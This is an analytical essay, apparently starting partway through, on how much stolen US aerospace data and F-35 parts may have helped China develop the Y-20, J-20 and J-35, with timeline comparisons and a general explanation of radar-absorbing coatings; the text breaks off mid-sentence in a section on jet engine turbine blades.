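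China's engineers also had Il-76s to examine and repair. Antonov, the Ukrainian company that had helped design the wing of China's ARJ21 airliner, reportedly also advised on the Y-20, though neither side has published the terms. Its engineers had spent decades designing transports and could answer questions beyond what a stolen file covered.

Xi'an's factory had built bombers derived from the Soviet Tu-16 and made parts for Boeing airliners. It also made the wings and much of the fuselage of the ARJ21, which first flew in November 2008. Through this work, its staff learned to build large wings and pressurised fuselages, which made the C-17 files easier to use but also less necessary.

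### How much time the files could have saved

Other countries' transport programs show roughly how long such an aircraft takes to develop without stolen C-17 data. The comparison is only approximate because each start date below is either a formal launch or a development contract.

| Aircraft | Start | First flight | Delivery or service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-17, United States | December 1985 | September 1991 | January 1995 | 9 years 1 month |
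| Kawasaki C-2, Japan | 2001 | January 2010 | June 2016 | about 15 years |
| A400M, Europe | May 2003 | December 2009 | August 2013 | 10 years 3 months |
| C-390, Brazil | April 2009 | February 2015 | September 2019 | 10 years 5 months |
| Y-20, China | June 2007 | January 2013 | July 2016 | 9 years 1 month |

China took as long with the Y-20 as the United States had with the C-17, and a little over a year less than Europe and Brazil took with their transports. That was quick for a country building its first heavy transport, but not so quick that only theft could explain it. Europe also had to wait for a new engine for the A400M, while China used one that had been flying for decades.

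The C-17 files may have saved no time. No public document shows that they reached Tang's designers. Su said in court that he had earned nothing from the scheme, so the aircraft makers may not have been eager to buy the files. Military intelligence could still have given them the files for free.

If the files saved two years, the Y-20 would have taken about eleven years without them, and the work between January 2010 and the first flight would have taken five years instead of three. That is possible for an inexperienced builder, but it attributes to the files most of the help that China also got from Antonov, the Il-76 and its own airliner work. The saving could be larger only if the files had warned the designers of a serious fault, like the structural weakness that delayed Japan's C-2 after ground tests revealed it, and no public evidence suggests that they did.

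Stolen files could do less to shorten the three and a half years of flight testing, and they probably did not speed up the version with Chinese engines, which had to wait for the WS-20. For the first version, the dates are consistent with the files having saved between zero and about two years, most likely less than one.

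## The J-20 fighter and the F-35 files

The J-20 is China's first stealth fighter and the usual example when people argue that hacking helps weapons programs. The Chengdu Aircraft Corporation first flew it in January 2011, and it entered service around 2017. By then Chinese hackers had spent years copying files on the F-35, the newest American stealth fighter, with the earliest reported intrusions dating from 2007. Su Bin's group started later and is known to have taken little data on fighters.

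The Chinese air force chose Chengdu's design in 2008, so the stolen files came too late to affect the aircraft's basic layout. They could still have influenced almost everything inside it.

### What the hackers took

In April 2009 Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in The Wall Street Journal that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. The intruders had entered through the networks of two or three contractors, and at least one breach seems to have occurred in Turkey. Investigators traced the attacks to internet addresses that Chinese hackers had used before. They could not tell exactly what the intruders had taken, because the intruders encrypted the data as they removed it.

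The hackers also broke into the system that diagnoses maintenance faults in flight. But officials told Gorman and colleagues that the hackers had not reached the most sensitive material. Data on the flight controls and sensors, for example, was stored on computers not connected to the internet.

A Pentagon spokesman said he was "not aware of any specific concerns", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did hackers break into a top-secret USAF program?*, and Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main builder, said it knew of no breach of classified information. Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program* pointed out that Lockheed and the newspaper could both be right, since hackers can steal a lot without touching a classified file. The Conversation quotes Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, who told the Senate in 2013 that the theft of unclassified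 files cut the cost and lead time of adversaries' own designs.

The most specific list of stolen items comes from National Security Agency (NSA) slides that Edward Snowden leaked and Der Spiegel published in *Analysis of Chinese Methods and Performed Actions* (2015). One slide lists the numbers and types of radar modules, detailed engine schematics, methods for cooling gases, treatments for leading and trailing edges, and maps of heating on the aft deck, near the engine exhaust.

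Nextgov's *Chinese Cyber Spies Stole Australian and U.S. Fighter Jet Secrets* (2015) puts the stolen F-35 data at "many terabytes". The better-known figure of 50 terabytes is the NSA's total for all the Chinese thefts it described, in which refuelling schedules and the records of 33,000 Air Force officers were also taken.

The radar item on the slide is the number of modules, a basic specification that many suppliers would know. It may therefore not contradict the officials who said that sensor data was out of reach. A copyist needs to know how to manufacture a module and program the radar, and the slide has no information on either.

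### Building a fighter or shooting one down

The NSA slide gives only headings, so the uses below are inferences from what such documents normally contain.

| Stolen item | Use to a fighter designer | Use to an air-defence designer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and types of radar modules | A standard to aim for | An estimate of how far the F-35 can see |
| Engine schematics and cooling methods | Ideas for an engine, if factories can make the parts | Clues to how hot the exhaust is |
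| Edge treatments | Where to put radar-absorbing material and how to shape it | The radar frequencies that the material absorbs least |
| Heat maps of the aft deck | Where the skin needs heat-resistant material | The angles from which a heat-seeking sensor sees the aircraft best |
| Maintenance data | Which parts wear out | How often the aircraft can fly |

A single stolen item, such as the number of modules in the F-35's radar, can bring only a modest gain. A modern fighter's radar sends and receives through many small modules. Adding modules increases power, narrows the beam and enlarges the area that catches the echo. If the modules themselves stay the same, range grows roughly with their number to the power of three-quarters, so doubling the number increases range by about 68 percent. Outside analysts estimate that the J-20's radar has between about 1,850 and 2,200 modules, based partly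 on the size of the aircraft's nose. The estimated range differs by only about 14 percent between those two figures. Chinese analysts could have made a similar estimate for the F-35 from photographs, and the stolen number would have made it more precise.

The files were probably useful soonest in air defence, because the designer of a heat-seeking sensor can use a heat map directly. The first F-35 squadron became ready for combat in July 2015, so Chinese engineers could have had up to eight years to prepare for the aircraft. Officials told Gorman and colleagues in 2009 that the theft might make the F-35 easier to defend against, and the Washington Free Beacon later made the same point about the NSA's list. However, the hackers took the data while the F-35 was still in development, so some of it must have gone out of date.

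Nobody outside China knows what its air defences gained from the stolen files. Military Times describes a 2026 study of how the Chinese military understands American stealth, by Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Ecklebe found that articles in Chinese journals describe stealth as a technical problem that new sensors, such as low-frequency radars, could soon solve. He thinks these sensors are either unproven or seriously limited, for example in accuracy. In his view, China's defences are formidable because they combine data from many radars, passive detectors and satellites. Stolen files could help China design the individual sensors, but China itself had to build the network.

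### What came before the thefts

Chengdu had worked for decades on fighters with canards, small wings ahead of the main wing. It put them on the J-9, a project cancelled in the 1970s, and on the J-10, which first flew in 1998. In 2001 Song Wencong, a senior Chengdu designer, described the general layout of the future J-20 in an internal paper. The layout combined canards with extensions along the wing roots, and he calculated that it would produce 1.2 times the lift of an ordinary canard aircraft with a triangular wing. He wrote the paper six years before the earliest reported F-35 intrusion.

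The first J-20 prototype flew on 11 January 2011 and the second in May 2012. The third, which flew on 1 March 2014, had many visible changes. Small-scale production had begun by December 2015, and Chinese media reported that the fighter had entered service in March 2017. The first combat unit followed in February 2018.

OODA Loop's *US Congressional Report Warns That China Is Getting Even Better at Stealing* (2016) lists stolen F-35 secrets that American intelligence agencies reportedly detected in two Chinese fighters, the J-20 and J-31. The secrets involved the targeting sensor, the radar-absorbing coatings and the engine nozzles. The table compares these and other disputed features with what anyone could have learned legally.

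| Feature | First seen on the J-20 | Available without theft |
|---|---|---|
| Canards and triangular wing | 2011, but in Song's 2001 paper | Chengdu's own J-9 and J-10 |
| Nose with sharp side edges | 2011 | Photographs of the F-22, which has a similar nose |
| Air inlets with a bump in place of a separate plate | 2011, reshaped by 2014 | A Chinese export fighter flew with them in 2006 |
| Sensor window under the nose | 2014 | The shape of the window, but not the sensor behind it |
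| New stealth coating | 2014 | General research on absorbing materials, but not Lockheed's recipe |
| Engine nozzles set deeper in the body | 2014 | The outline, from photographs |
| Nozzles with sawtooth edges | 2014, on one prototype | The outline, from photographs |

All three features on OODA Loop's list appeared after the thefts. That timing is consistent with Chengdu using the stolen files, but it is weak evidence because early prototypes often fly without their final sensors and coatings. The sensor is the most informative of the three. Its window appeared in 2014, but a Beijing company was still developing a targeting sensor for the J-20 in 2015. If the Chinese had the F-35's sensor designs, they still needed years to produce a working sensor of their own.

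### What American officials claimed

The strongest claim dates from March 2014. In Fox News' *Stolen F-35 secrets now showing up in China's stealth fighter*, unnamed officials said that a Chinese military hacking unit in the Chengdu area had taken the F-35 data and passed it to AVIC, the state aircraft company. They said that AVIC's subsidiary Chengdu then used the data in the J-20. This is better than an argument from resemblance because it describes how the files reached the designers, which nobody has done for the C-17 files and the Y-20. But the officials gave no names, produced no document, and did not say which parts of the aircraft had changed. According to Carter's *Chinese Stealth Fighter Operating With Stolen U.S. Technology*, Lockheed responded to questions about the claim by discussing its network security, and neither confirmed nor denied it. China called the accusations groundless.

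In 2023 James Anderson, who had briefly run the Pentagon's policy office, made a similar claim. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes him as saying that espionage had made the J-20 "more advanced than it otherwise would be". He was describing the aircraft's quality and did not say how many years, if any, China had saved.

Matt McInnis, a China specialist at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, said that Russian technology and espionage together had cut China's gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. His estimate covers much more than the J-20, and he did not separate what China stole from what it bought.

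Some of the suspicion arose from how quickly China developed the J-20. In CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*, James Lewis wrote in 2011 that aviation experts had not expected such an advanced aircraft so soon. He found this suspicious because China tended to be slow with other advanced technologies. But around the time of the J-20's first runway tests, an American intelligence officer named Dorsett told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the United States had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon new Chinese weapons would enter service. Lewis himself called the use of stolen technology a hypothesis that he had too little data to judge.

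The main reason for doubt is that the J-20 and F-35 are very different aircraft. The J-20 is about 21 metres long, has two engines and was designed chiefly to fight other aircraft. The F-35 is less than 16 metres long, has one engine and no canards, and much of its role is attacking ground targets. Chengdu's engineers would have had to redo almost everything in the F-35's structural drawings to use them, as Xi'an's would have with the C-17's fuselage. But they could have used the F-35's coatings, edge treatments and test methods, which would hardly show in a photograph.

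### Wreckage from Serbia and a Russian prototype

Besides the F-35 files, Chengdu may have studied wreckage from the F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, though China denies having obtained any. Lewis calls the denial "specious" because China was helping Serbia at the time and the Serbs had large pieces to share.

Wreckage from an F-117 would have given Chinese chemists a real stealth coating to analyse, which a drawing cannot provide. It would have been less useful for the J-20's shape. The F-117 had flat panels because 1970s computers could not calculate radar reflections from curved surfaces, whereas the J-20 has smooth curves. The wreckage arrived at a good time, when Chinese designers were beginning their studies.

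Lewis also mentions an alleged break-in around 2001 at China Lake, a US Navy weapons laboratory in California, in which hackers took files on stealth. If that happened, China had American stealth data years before the F-35 intrusions, and some of what people attribute to the F-35 files may have come from the earlier theft.

China's aircraft factories also learned from legal business. When the American company McDonnell Douglas assembled airliners in Shanghai in the early 1990s, Chinese staff photographed and measured the machinery while the plant was empty. The workers also gained tacit knowledge from using American methods every day, and they could take that knowledge to other Chinese companies.

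Russians have accused China of copying the J-20 from the MiG 1.44, a twin-engine prototype with canards that Russia abandoned after a couple of flights in 2000. According to Sandboxx's *The man who stole America’s stealth fighter secrets for China*, the accusation rests largely on how similar the two aircraft look overall. Chengdu had designed canard fighters a generation earlier, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying. Lewis notes a similar suspicion about the J-10, which resembled Israel's cancelled Lavi fighter, but he doubts that the Lavi contributed directly to the J-20.

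Russia's most certain contribution to the J-20 was the engine. The prototypes and the first aircraft in service used Russian engines, so Chengdu did not have to wait for a Chinese one.

### Nine years or twenty

The J-20 looks like a fast program or an ordinary one, depending on when the count starts.

| Aircraft | Early studies | Design chosen | First flight | Service | Studies to service | Choice to service |
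|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 | 1981 | 1991 | 1997 | 2005 | 24 years | 14 years |
| F-35 | 1993 | 2001 | 2006 | 2015 | 22 years | 14 years |
| J-20 | late 1990s | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 | about 20 years | 9 years |

China has not published a start date for the J-20. Western intelligence agencies used the name J-XX for several Chinese fighter studies of the 1990s, and counting from those gives a development time of twenty years. The Aviationist puts the start of development in 2006 or 2007, which gives about ten. The American dates also depend on what is counted, because the first flights in the table exclude the demonstrators Lockheed flew before winning the contracts, in 1990 for the F-22 and 2000 for the F-35.

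After choosing a design, China took five years less than the United States. Theft could explain part of that difference, but there are other good explanations. The US government cut and delayed the F-22 after the Soviet collapse, and Lockheed had to design three versions of the F-35, including one that lands vertically. Chengdu built only one version of the J-20 and bought the engines for it.

China may also have accepted a less finished aircraft. Gilli and Gilli cite anonymous Chinese sources who said the air force rushed the J-20 into service because of tension in the South China Sea. In 2017 the J-20 still had problems with its flight controls, coatings and infrared sensor.

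The time between prototypes gives a rough idea of how much time the files could have saved. Chengdu took nearly two years to get from the second prototype to the much improved third. If the stolen data on coatings, edges and heat spared its engineers another such redesign, it saved about two years, or possibly three if that redesign would also have delayed testing. It could also have saved no time, because the most sensitive F-35 data was reportedly out of reach and Chengdu had other sources for much of the rest.

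An estimate of zero to three years saved therefore seems reasonable for a fighter as good as the J-20 of 2017. The files probably had less effect on when the J-20 entered service, because an air force willing to accept an unfinished fighter in 2017 might have accepted a slightly worse one that year without them.

### The J-20 in late 2026

China had probably received about 500 J-20s by mid-2026, according to Andreas Rupprecht, a specialist on Chinese military aircraft quoted in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026). *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) gave the same estimate in December and compared it with the 187 F-22s that the United States built.

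Justin Bronk, an air power analyst at the British think tank RUSI, estimates that China's J-20 production grew from about 20 a year in 2020 to 120 a year by 2025. Over the same period, the fleet grew from around 50 aircraft to at least 320, according to his figures in Firstpost's *More 5th generation fighter jets with China*.

These estimates do not fully agree. Rupprecht identified the 300th J-20 from a serial number in autumn 2025, and adding 120 a year gives about 400 by mid-2026, not 500. The 300th aircraft may have left the factory long before anyone photographed it, or output may be higher than Bronk thinks. But 19FortyFive notes that some people doubt even the figure of 120. A total between 400 and 500 is a safe enough estimate, and even 400 is more than twice the number of F-22s the United States has.

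The J-20's stealth is much harder to judge. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of its radar cross-section, a measure of how much radar energy the aircraft reflects. An aircraft that reflects sixteen times as much as its designers intended can therefore be detected from twice as far away. Outsiders would have to measure the J-20 to know whether it has such a flaw, and China sometimes fits it with reflectors that hide its true radar cross-section.

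Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded the US air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was nothing "to lose a lot of sleep over". In 2023 he said it was not a "dominating aircraft at this point" (TWZ, *China's J-20 isn't a dominating aircraft, USAF general says*, 2023). But he had also said in 2022 that the Air Force's old E-3 radar aircraft could not detect the J-20 early enough. He was arguing for replacing the E-3, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

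Gargagliano (2025) is more dismissive in *The myth of Russia and China’s peer stealth threat*. He suggests that the J-20 may reflect about as much radar energy as the F/A-18 Super Hornet, which is not a stealth aircraft, but he offers no measurement. His better argument is that the United States can test new radars and fighters against stealth aircraft that have survived real air defences, while China can test only against its own unproven designs. He accepts that Chinese engineers have built airframes with low radar reflections, which they can measure on the ground, but they lack proof that these airframes work in combat.

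He also wrote that F-22s and F-35s would outnumber J-20s four to one in a war, but he assumed that China had perhaps 300 J-20s. With 500 J-20s and the same number of American aircraft, the ratio would be about two and a half to one. It would be lower near China, because the United States keeps its fighters all over the world. Brigadier General Doug Wickert of the US Air Force predicted in early 2025 that by 2027 China would have five fifth-generation fighters for every three American ones based west of the International Date Line.

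Chengdu is still changing the aircraft. *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) describes a version that China unveiled in September 2025 and flew at an air show rehearsal on 4 December 2026. It has a deeper spine and a modified nose. Some prototypes had a darker finish that may be an improved radar-absorbing coating, but the aircraft at the rehearsal had the older finish and an interim Chinese engine.

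Ecklebe suggests that copying hardware may have misled China about American stealth. He argues that Chinese planners see advanced technology as its foundation, when the United States relies at least as much on tactics and on combining stealth aircraft with other forces. Stolen engineering files would encourage this mistake, because they describe the aircraft but contain little about how pilots use it. He also reports that unreliable engines limit how often J-20s can fly.

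### Had China caught up?

In 2019, Gilli and Gilli wrote that China had not caught up with the F-22. They were right about the J-20 as it was then. China had only about 50 of them, with Russian engines and known faults.

The claim no longer holds for production. Gilli and Gilli stressed how hard it is to find the skilled workers, precise tools and experience needed to build a stealth fighter, but Chengdu has since acquired enough of all three to build about 120 J-20s a year. The United States never built F-22s nearly that fast. If the J-20 is as stealthy as China says, China has caught up with the F-22, which entered service in 2005.

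Nobody outside China can yet settle the doubts that Gilli and Gilli raised about the J-20's stealth and software, because no J-20 has fought and China does not let outsiders test one. They also compared the J-20 with the F-22, but the United States has moved on to the F-35 and is developing a successor to the F-22.

Most of the growth in J-20 production came more than thirteen years after the first F-35 intrusions, so it does not make the stolen files look more valuable. The growth fits what Gilli and Gilli said about tacit knowledge, since Chengdu had been building production J-20s for about ten years when it reached 120 a year. If they made a mistake, it was underestimating how quickly a rich country can gain that experience once it has a working design.

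## The J-31 and J-35, and the F-35 parts that reached Hong Kong

Shenyang Aircraft Corporation lost to Chengdu in the contest to build what became the J-20, then developed a smaller stealth fighter with its own money. The prototype, which Western observers called the J-31, first flew on 31 October 2012. It looked so much like the F-35 that people have called it a copy ever since. But China did not announce that the finished aircraft, the J-35, was in service until 3 September 2025, nearly thirteen years after that flight, which seems slow for a company that supposedly had the F-35's files.

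In May 2026, two F-35 parts left Australia for the United States but ended up in Hong Kong. They arrived too late to help with the first J-35s, but they raise the question of what a rival can learn from physical parts that it cannot learn from stolen data.

### A fighter without a buyer

Shenyang offered its prototype, as the FC-31, to countries that could not afford the F-35 or that the United States would not sell it to. The prototype flew at the 2014 Zhuhai air show with two Russian engines that trailed black smoke. No foreign air force ordered it, and the Chinese air force already had the J-20.

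Shenyang kept revising the aircraft. The second prototype flew on 23 December 2016. It was half a metre longer than the first, its maximum take-off weight was three tonnes higher, and it had Chinese engines, new tail fins and a targeting sensor. By late 2018 the Chinese military was reportedly interested in it. The navy had no stealth fighter for its carriers, and its first carrier with catapults, the Fujian, was still years from service.

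The naval J-35 first flew on 29 October 2021. Its wings fold to save space on deck, and they are larger than the prototype's so that it can land slowly. It also has a hook to catch the wires on the deck and a bar that attaches it to the catapult. The air force version, the J-35A, followed on 26 September 2023 with a smaller wing and one nose wheel instead of two.

China had built at least 57 of the two versions by October 2025. In September 2025 it released film of J-35s taking off from the carrier Fujian by electromagnetic catapult, which the US Navy had not yet done with an F-35. In November 2026, *One year on, Fujian carrier pushes toward full combat capability* (Liang and Guo, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the carrier as still moving from initial to full combat capability. *China urged to fast-track carrier fleet upgrades as Japan boosts strike power* (Wei,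 2026) quoted a former Chinese naval officer who thought the carrier groups had too few stealth fighters.

El Español's *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio* (2026) reported stronger engines, better sensors and more weapons for the J-35A after little more than a year in service. Shenyang is again looking for foreign buyers and unveiled an export version in May 2026. Pakistan plans to buy up to 40, although its defence minister had dismissed talk of early deliveries as speculation a year earlier. The J-35A that landed at Zhuhai in November 2026 carried the logo of AVIC, the state aircraft company, instead of air force markings. *China's J-35A stealth fighter arrives in Zhuhai for first-ever static display* (Sun, 2026) quoted observers who took this as a possible sign that the jet is for sale.

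### How alike the J-35 and the F-35 are

The table separates what anyone can learn about the F-35 from photographs from what a copyist could learn only from stolen files.

| Feature | F-35 | J-35 | Visible in photographs | Hidden without files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Slanted sides, aligned edges, two tail fins that lean outward | Much the same | The angles | How much each angle reduces the radar echo |
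| Engines | One | Two | Number, outline of the nozzles | Cooling, internal parts |
| Weapons bays | Two, side by side | One long bay in the centre | Position and size | Seals, door motors, how a missile leaves at high speed |
| Air intakes | A bump in place of a separate plate | The same | The bump | The duct behind it |
| Sensors | Window under the nose, cameras around the body | The same layout | Their positions | Detectors, lenses, cooling |
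| Software | Combines the sensors' readings into one picture | Reportedly similar | Nothing | The source code |

The J-35 resembles the F-35 most in the features visible in photographs. The largest difference is that the J-35 has two engines and the F-35 has one. Two engines need a different rear fuselage and leave room for a different weapons bay. The F-35 is also short and thick, partly because one version carries a large fan behind the cockpit for vertical landing and the other versions share much of its shape. Shenyang's aircraft didn't need room for a fan, and it is slimmer and about a metre and a half longer. Shenyang's engineers would have had to redraw nearly every structural part of the F-35 to use its design.

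Early J-35s have two engines but slightly less total thrust than the single-engine F-35. Their engines produce about 93 kilonewtons each, or 186 together, while the F-35's produces about 191. The planned replacement engines should produce 110 to 116 each, which would give the J-35 about 15 to 21 percent more thrust than the F-35. In 凤凰网's *歼-35A首次以真机形式静态展示，一个细节引发关注* (2026), a Chinese news report, the commentator Fu Qianshao claimed that the J-35A beats other stealth fighters on the export market in range, radar and stealth, but even he said its advantage in thrust would depend on getting better engines later.

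American intelligence agencies reportedly found stolen F-35 secrets in the targeting sensors, coatings and engine nozzles of both the J-31 and the J-20. If so, Shenyang was slow to use them on the J-31. Its first prototype had plain round nozzles and no targeting sensor. The sensor appeared in 2016, and nozzles with sawtooth edges, which scatter radar waves, appeared in 2022. A nozzle is part of the engine, so Shenyang could do little with a stolen nozzle design while it was buying complete engines from Russia.

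Outsiders can't judge how stealthy the J-35 is, how well its coating lasts or how good its software is. Even an aircraft's owner has difficulty assessing its software. The F-35, for example, relies on mission data files that help its sensors recognise threats such as enemy radars. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, once reported that the laboratory preparing these files lacked the equipment to test them fully. More recently, when American forces had already received 812 F-35s, DOT&E doubted that the military could adequately test the aircraft's latest upgrade, because too few test aircraft had the right hardware and instruments.

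### Why it took nearly thirteen years

The time from the J-31's first flight to the J-35's entry into service divides into three parts.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| First prototype to second prototype | 4 years 2 months |
| Second prototype to the naval J-35's first flight | 4 years 10 months |
| J-35's first flight to service | 3 years 10 months |

Shenyang spent the first nine years flying demonstrators, aircraft that show a customer what a company could build. The F-35's demonstrator flew in October 2000, almost fifteen years before the first squadron was ready for combat. Measured from the first demonstrator flight, the Chinese program was about two years faster than the American one. China also moved quickly once it had a design that the military wanted, as the J-20 took about six years from first flight to service.

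Most of the early delay probably came from the lack of a customer. A company paying for its own fighter builds few prototypes and tests them slowly, and Shenyang waited four years to fly its second. If the F-35 files saved Shenyang two years of design work before 2012, the J-31 then waited several years longer than that for a buyer. The files may still have helped with the design, but they could not have brought the J-35 into service sooner while it had no buyer.

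The files might also have helped Shenyang continue the program by making the first prototype cheap enough to build. If so, the theft may have mattered more than any estimate of saved design time suggests. No public evidence supports this, and Shenyang had its own reasons to continue, since its rival had just won the air force's most important contract.

Engines explain less of the delay. Shenyang changed engines more than once but put the J-35 into service with a temporary type, as Chengdu had done with the J-20. The weak engines therefore limited the aircraft's performance more than they delayed its arrival. Their weakness also suggests that the F-35 engine schematics listed in the leaked NSA slides did not enable China to build an equivalent engine quickly.

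The redesigns don't settle whether the stolen data helped. If Shenyang had detailed F-35 files in 2012, the crude nozzles, the missing sensor and the later changes to the tail and body suggest that it couldn't yet use much of the data. But the navy also wanted a different aircraft from the one Shenyang had offered for export. An aircraft that lands hard on a ship needs a stronger body and landing gear, however good its original design was. The American F-35 was also adapted for carriers, with a larger wing than the air force version.

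Testing took less than four years, and for the naval version it also depended on the carrier Fujian, which did not begin sea trials until May 2024. The navy commissioned the ship in November 2025. If the J-35 had been ready in 2022, China would have had no catapult at sea to launch it. Stolen test plans could have helped Shenyang organise its flights, but they could not have sped up the carrier's completion.

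By the time the navy became interested, Shenyang could also get better help from Chengdu than from decade-old files. AVIC owned both companies, and Chengdu was already producing the J-20, so its engineers could explain what had gone wrong with their coatings and sensors. Wang Yongqing, a senior Shenyang designer quoted by Sun, also credits computer models of the whole aircraft with speeding up development. The F-35 files may have helped the J-20 first and reached Shenyang through Chengdu, but their direct value to the J-35 was probably small. I estimate that they brought it into service zero to two years sooner, most likely less than one.

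### The shipment to Hong Kong

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that an F-35 cockpit canopy and a weapons-bay door left Australia in late May 2026 for the United States, where they were to be inspected and then repaired or disposed of. UPS was carrying the box, which stopped in South Korea and then went to Hong Kong, where Chinese authorities took it.

Members of Congress knew about the missing parts nearly three months before the public did. *F-35 Parts Were Diverted to Hong Kong. Accident or Intelligence Operation?* (DefenseHub, 2026), from an anonymous newsletter that separates confirmed facts from reported ones, reports that Pentagon officials discussed the parts at a closed Senate hearing on 23 June. *F-35 Spare Parts Diverted to Hong Kong, Prompting U.S. and Australian Investigations* (Gray, 2026) also describes briefings for congressional staff that month. Politico broke the story on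 18 September, and Bloomberg added details on 23 September, the day China's leader, Xi Jinping, arrived in Washington on a state visit.

ABC News' *Pentagon investigates after China obtains parts from F-35 stealth fighter jet* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's F-35 office confirmed only "a shipment issue" and said it was trying to recover the parts. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, acknowledged that the parts had reached Hong Kong but denied that they were sensitive. A Lockheed Martin spokesperson called them "unserviceable and deemed low risk for exploitation" in The Jerusalem Post's *Sensitive F-35 parts diverted to Hong Kong end up in Chinese possession*. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation.

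On 29 September, Pentagon officials gave a fuller explanation to staff from two House committees. Powell (2026), in *UPS routing error sent F-35 parts through Hong Kong*, reported that the box should have travelled through South Korea and Taiwan to San Francisco, but a UPS employee missed instructions that banned certain countries from the route. When asked about this account, Lockheed said it had nothing to add or correct. An accident is therefore the most likely explanation, though the account comes from a report of a briefing, not a published investigation.

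| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Unserviceable F-35 parts went astray | The Pentagon's F-35 office, publicly |
| The parts reached Hong Kong | Australia's defence minister, publicly |
| They were a canopy and a weapons-bay door, both with radar-absorbing material | Bloomberg's unnamed sources and Powell's report |
| A UPS employee missed the routing instructions | Powell's report of the briefing |
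| Chinese authorities have the parts | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Chinese engineers have examined them | Nobody, publicly |

Officials had reason to play down the value of the parts they had lost, and politicians preparing for hearings had reason to stress it. Marles and Lockheed may be right that the risk is low, but neither has said what condition the coating was in.

Honrada (2026), in *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China’s rival J-35*, argues that such losses help China close the gap with the United States. He cites a November report in which GAO found that the Pentagon did not know the status of more than a million lost F-35 parts worth over $85 million. At about $85 each, most were probably small items such as fasteners. GAO's earlier count of losses also included parts that were damaged or destroyed. More seriously, the F-35 office had failed to record about 17,000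 parts on their way to maintenance, worth up to $2.5 billion, or as much as $147,000 each on average. These figures show that the United States could lose more valuable parts without noticing, but not that China has received any of them. Honrada offers no example of a J-35 part derived from one.

### What a coated sample can reveal

A radar-absorbing coating works partly by making reflections cancel. Some of the radar wave bounces off the surface of the coating, while the rest passes through, bounces off the metal underneath and comes back out. If the coating is a quarter of a wavelength thick, the two reflections are out of step and largely cancel each other. The material also turns some of the wave's energy into heat. For a single layer, the frequency it absorbs best is roughly

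frequency = speed of light ÷ (4 × thickness × slowing factor)

where the slowing factor is how much more slowly radar waves travel in the coating than in air. Many fighter radars work at around 10 gigahertz. If the coating slows the waves by a factor of five, it needs to be 1.5 millimetres thick to absorb that frequency best. Adding just 0.15 millimetres would shift the best frequency to about 9.1 gigahertz. Real coatings often use several layers to cover more frequencies.

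An engineer with a sample of the coating could use a microscope to count its layers and measure their thickness. Chemical tests could identify the binder and the particles mixed into it, and radar tests could measure how much the sample reflects at each frequency and angle. The canopy needs a different treatment, usually a very thin conductive film that keeps radar waves from entering the cockpit and bouncing off the seat and instruments. The door could reveal how Lockheed shapes the edges and seals the gap around a panel that must open in flight.

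But a finished coating contains little information about how the factory applied it. The engineer still has to find out how to prepare the surface, how fast to spray, how long to wait between layers, and what temperature and humidity the paint shop needs, and many of these choices leave no trace in the sample. He must then repeat the result over a whole aircraft, including its curves and corners, and on every aircraft that follows.

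Inspection and repair are just as difficult to learn from a sample. Measuring a single door gives its thickness at each point, but not how far that thickness can vary before Lockheed rejects the part. An air force also needs repair methods that mechanics can use at an ordinary base, and tools to find hidden damage. DefenseHub notes that the value of the two parts depends on their condition, how much coating remains and what their examiners already know. Existing knowledge favours China, whose factories have coated J-20s for more than a decade and may only need to learn why the American material performs better.

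### Stolen files and stolen objects

A design file can cover the whole aircraft, including the reasons for its designers' choices and the tolerances that a single sample can't reveal. A thief can also copy it without the owner noticing. But the file may describe a part that the designers later changed. Bradley Bowman, a defence analyst quoted by ABC News, argues that constant updates to American weapons counteract old thefts. The F-35 files from the first intrusions are nearly twenty years old, while a canopy used by an air force shows what Lockheed eventually built.

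An object can also contain details that nobody wrote down. The Americans who remade Fogbank could compare their version with the original material in old warheads, and Chinese chemists with a piece of F-35 coating could check their own version the same way. They would gain most if they also had the stolen files, because they could use the files to choose what to make and the sample to check the result.

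The Soviet copy of the B-29 showed that having an object does not mean a country can manufacture it quickly. China has at most a door and a canopy from the F-35, and its J-35s were in service before the box left Australia. If the parts help China's aircraft, they will help later J-35s or their successors, perhaps with a coating that absorbs more radar or lasts longer.

China's radar designers could use the parts sooner, because they only need to measure which frequencies the coating absorbs least, not make the coating themselves. The United States could not quickly recoat a fleet of more than 1,200 aircraft to make those measurements obsolete. But tuning a radar to those frequencies might help little, because most of the F-35's stealth comes from its shape, which designers cannot work out from two parts.

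## Jet engines: where stolen data met its limits

China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service with Russian engines because no Chinese engine was ready for it. Chinese engineers had been working on a modern fighter engine since 1986. They had foreign engines to take apart, and from 2010 Chinese hackers and spies targeted Western engine makers. A J-20 with Chinese engines first appeared in public in 2021, 35 years after the work began.

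Around the time China unveiled the J-20, Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College called the metallurgical skills needed for modern fighter engines a "bottleneck", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet*. Engine makers need those skills most for turbine blades.

### Making one turbine blade

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, a wheel with blades around its rim that drives the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size. In the WS-15, the engine that China designed for the J-20, the gas reportedly enters the turbine at about 1,580 °C, which is above the melting point of the nickel alloys in turbine blades, roughly 1,300 to 1,400 °C. The blades must also withstand the force of spinning. A 200-gram blade 25 centimetres from the axis, turning 14,000 times a minute, pulls outward with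 a force of about 11 tonnes.

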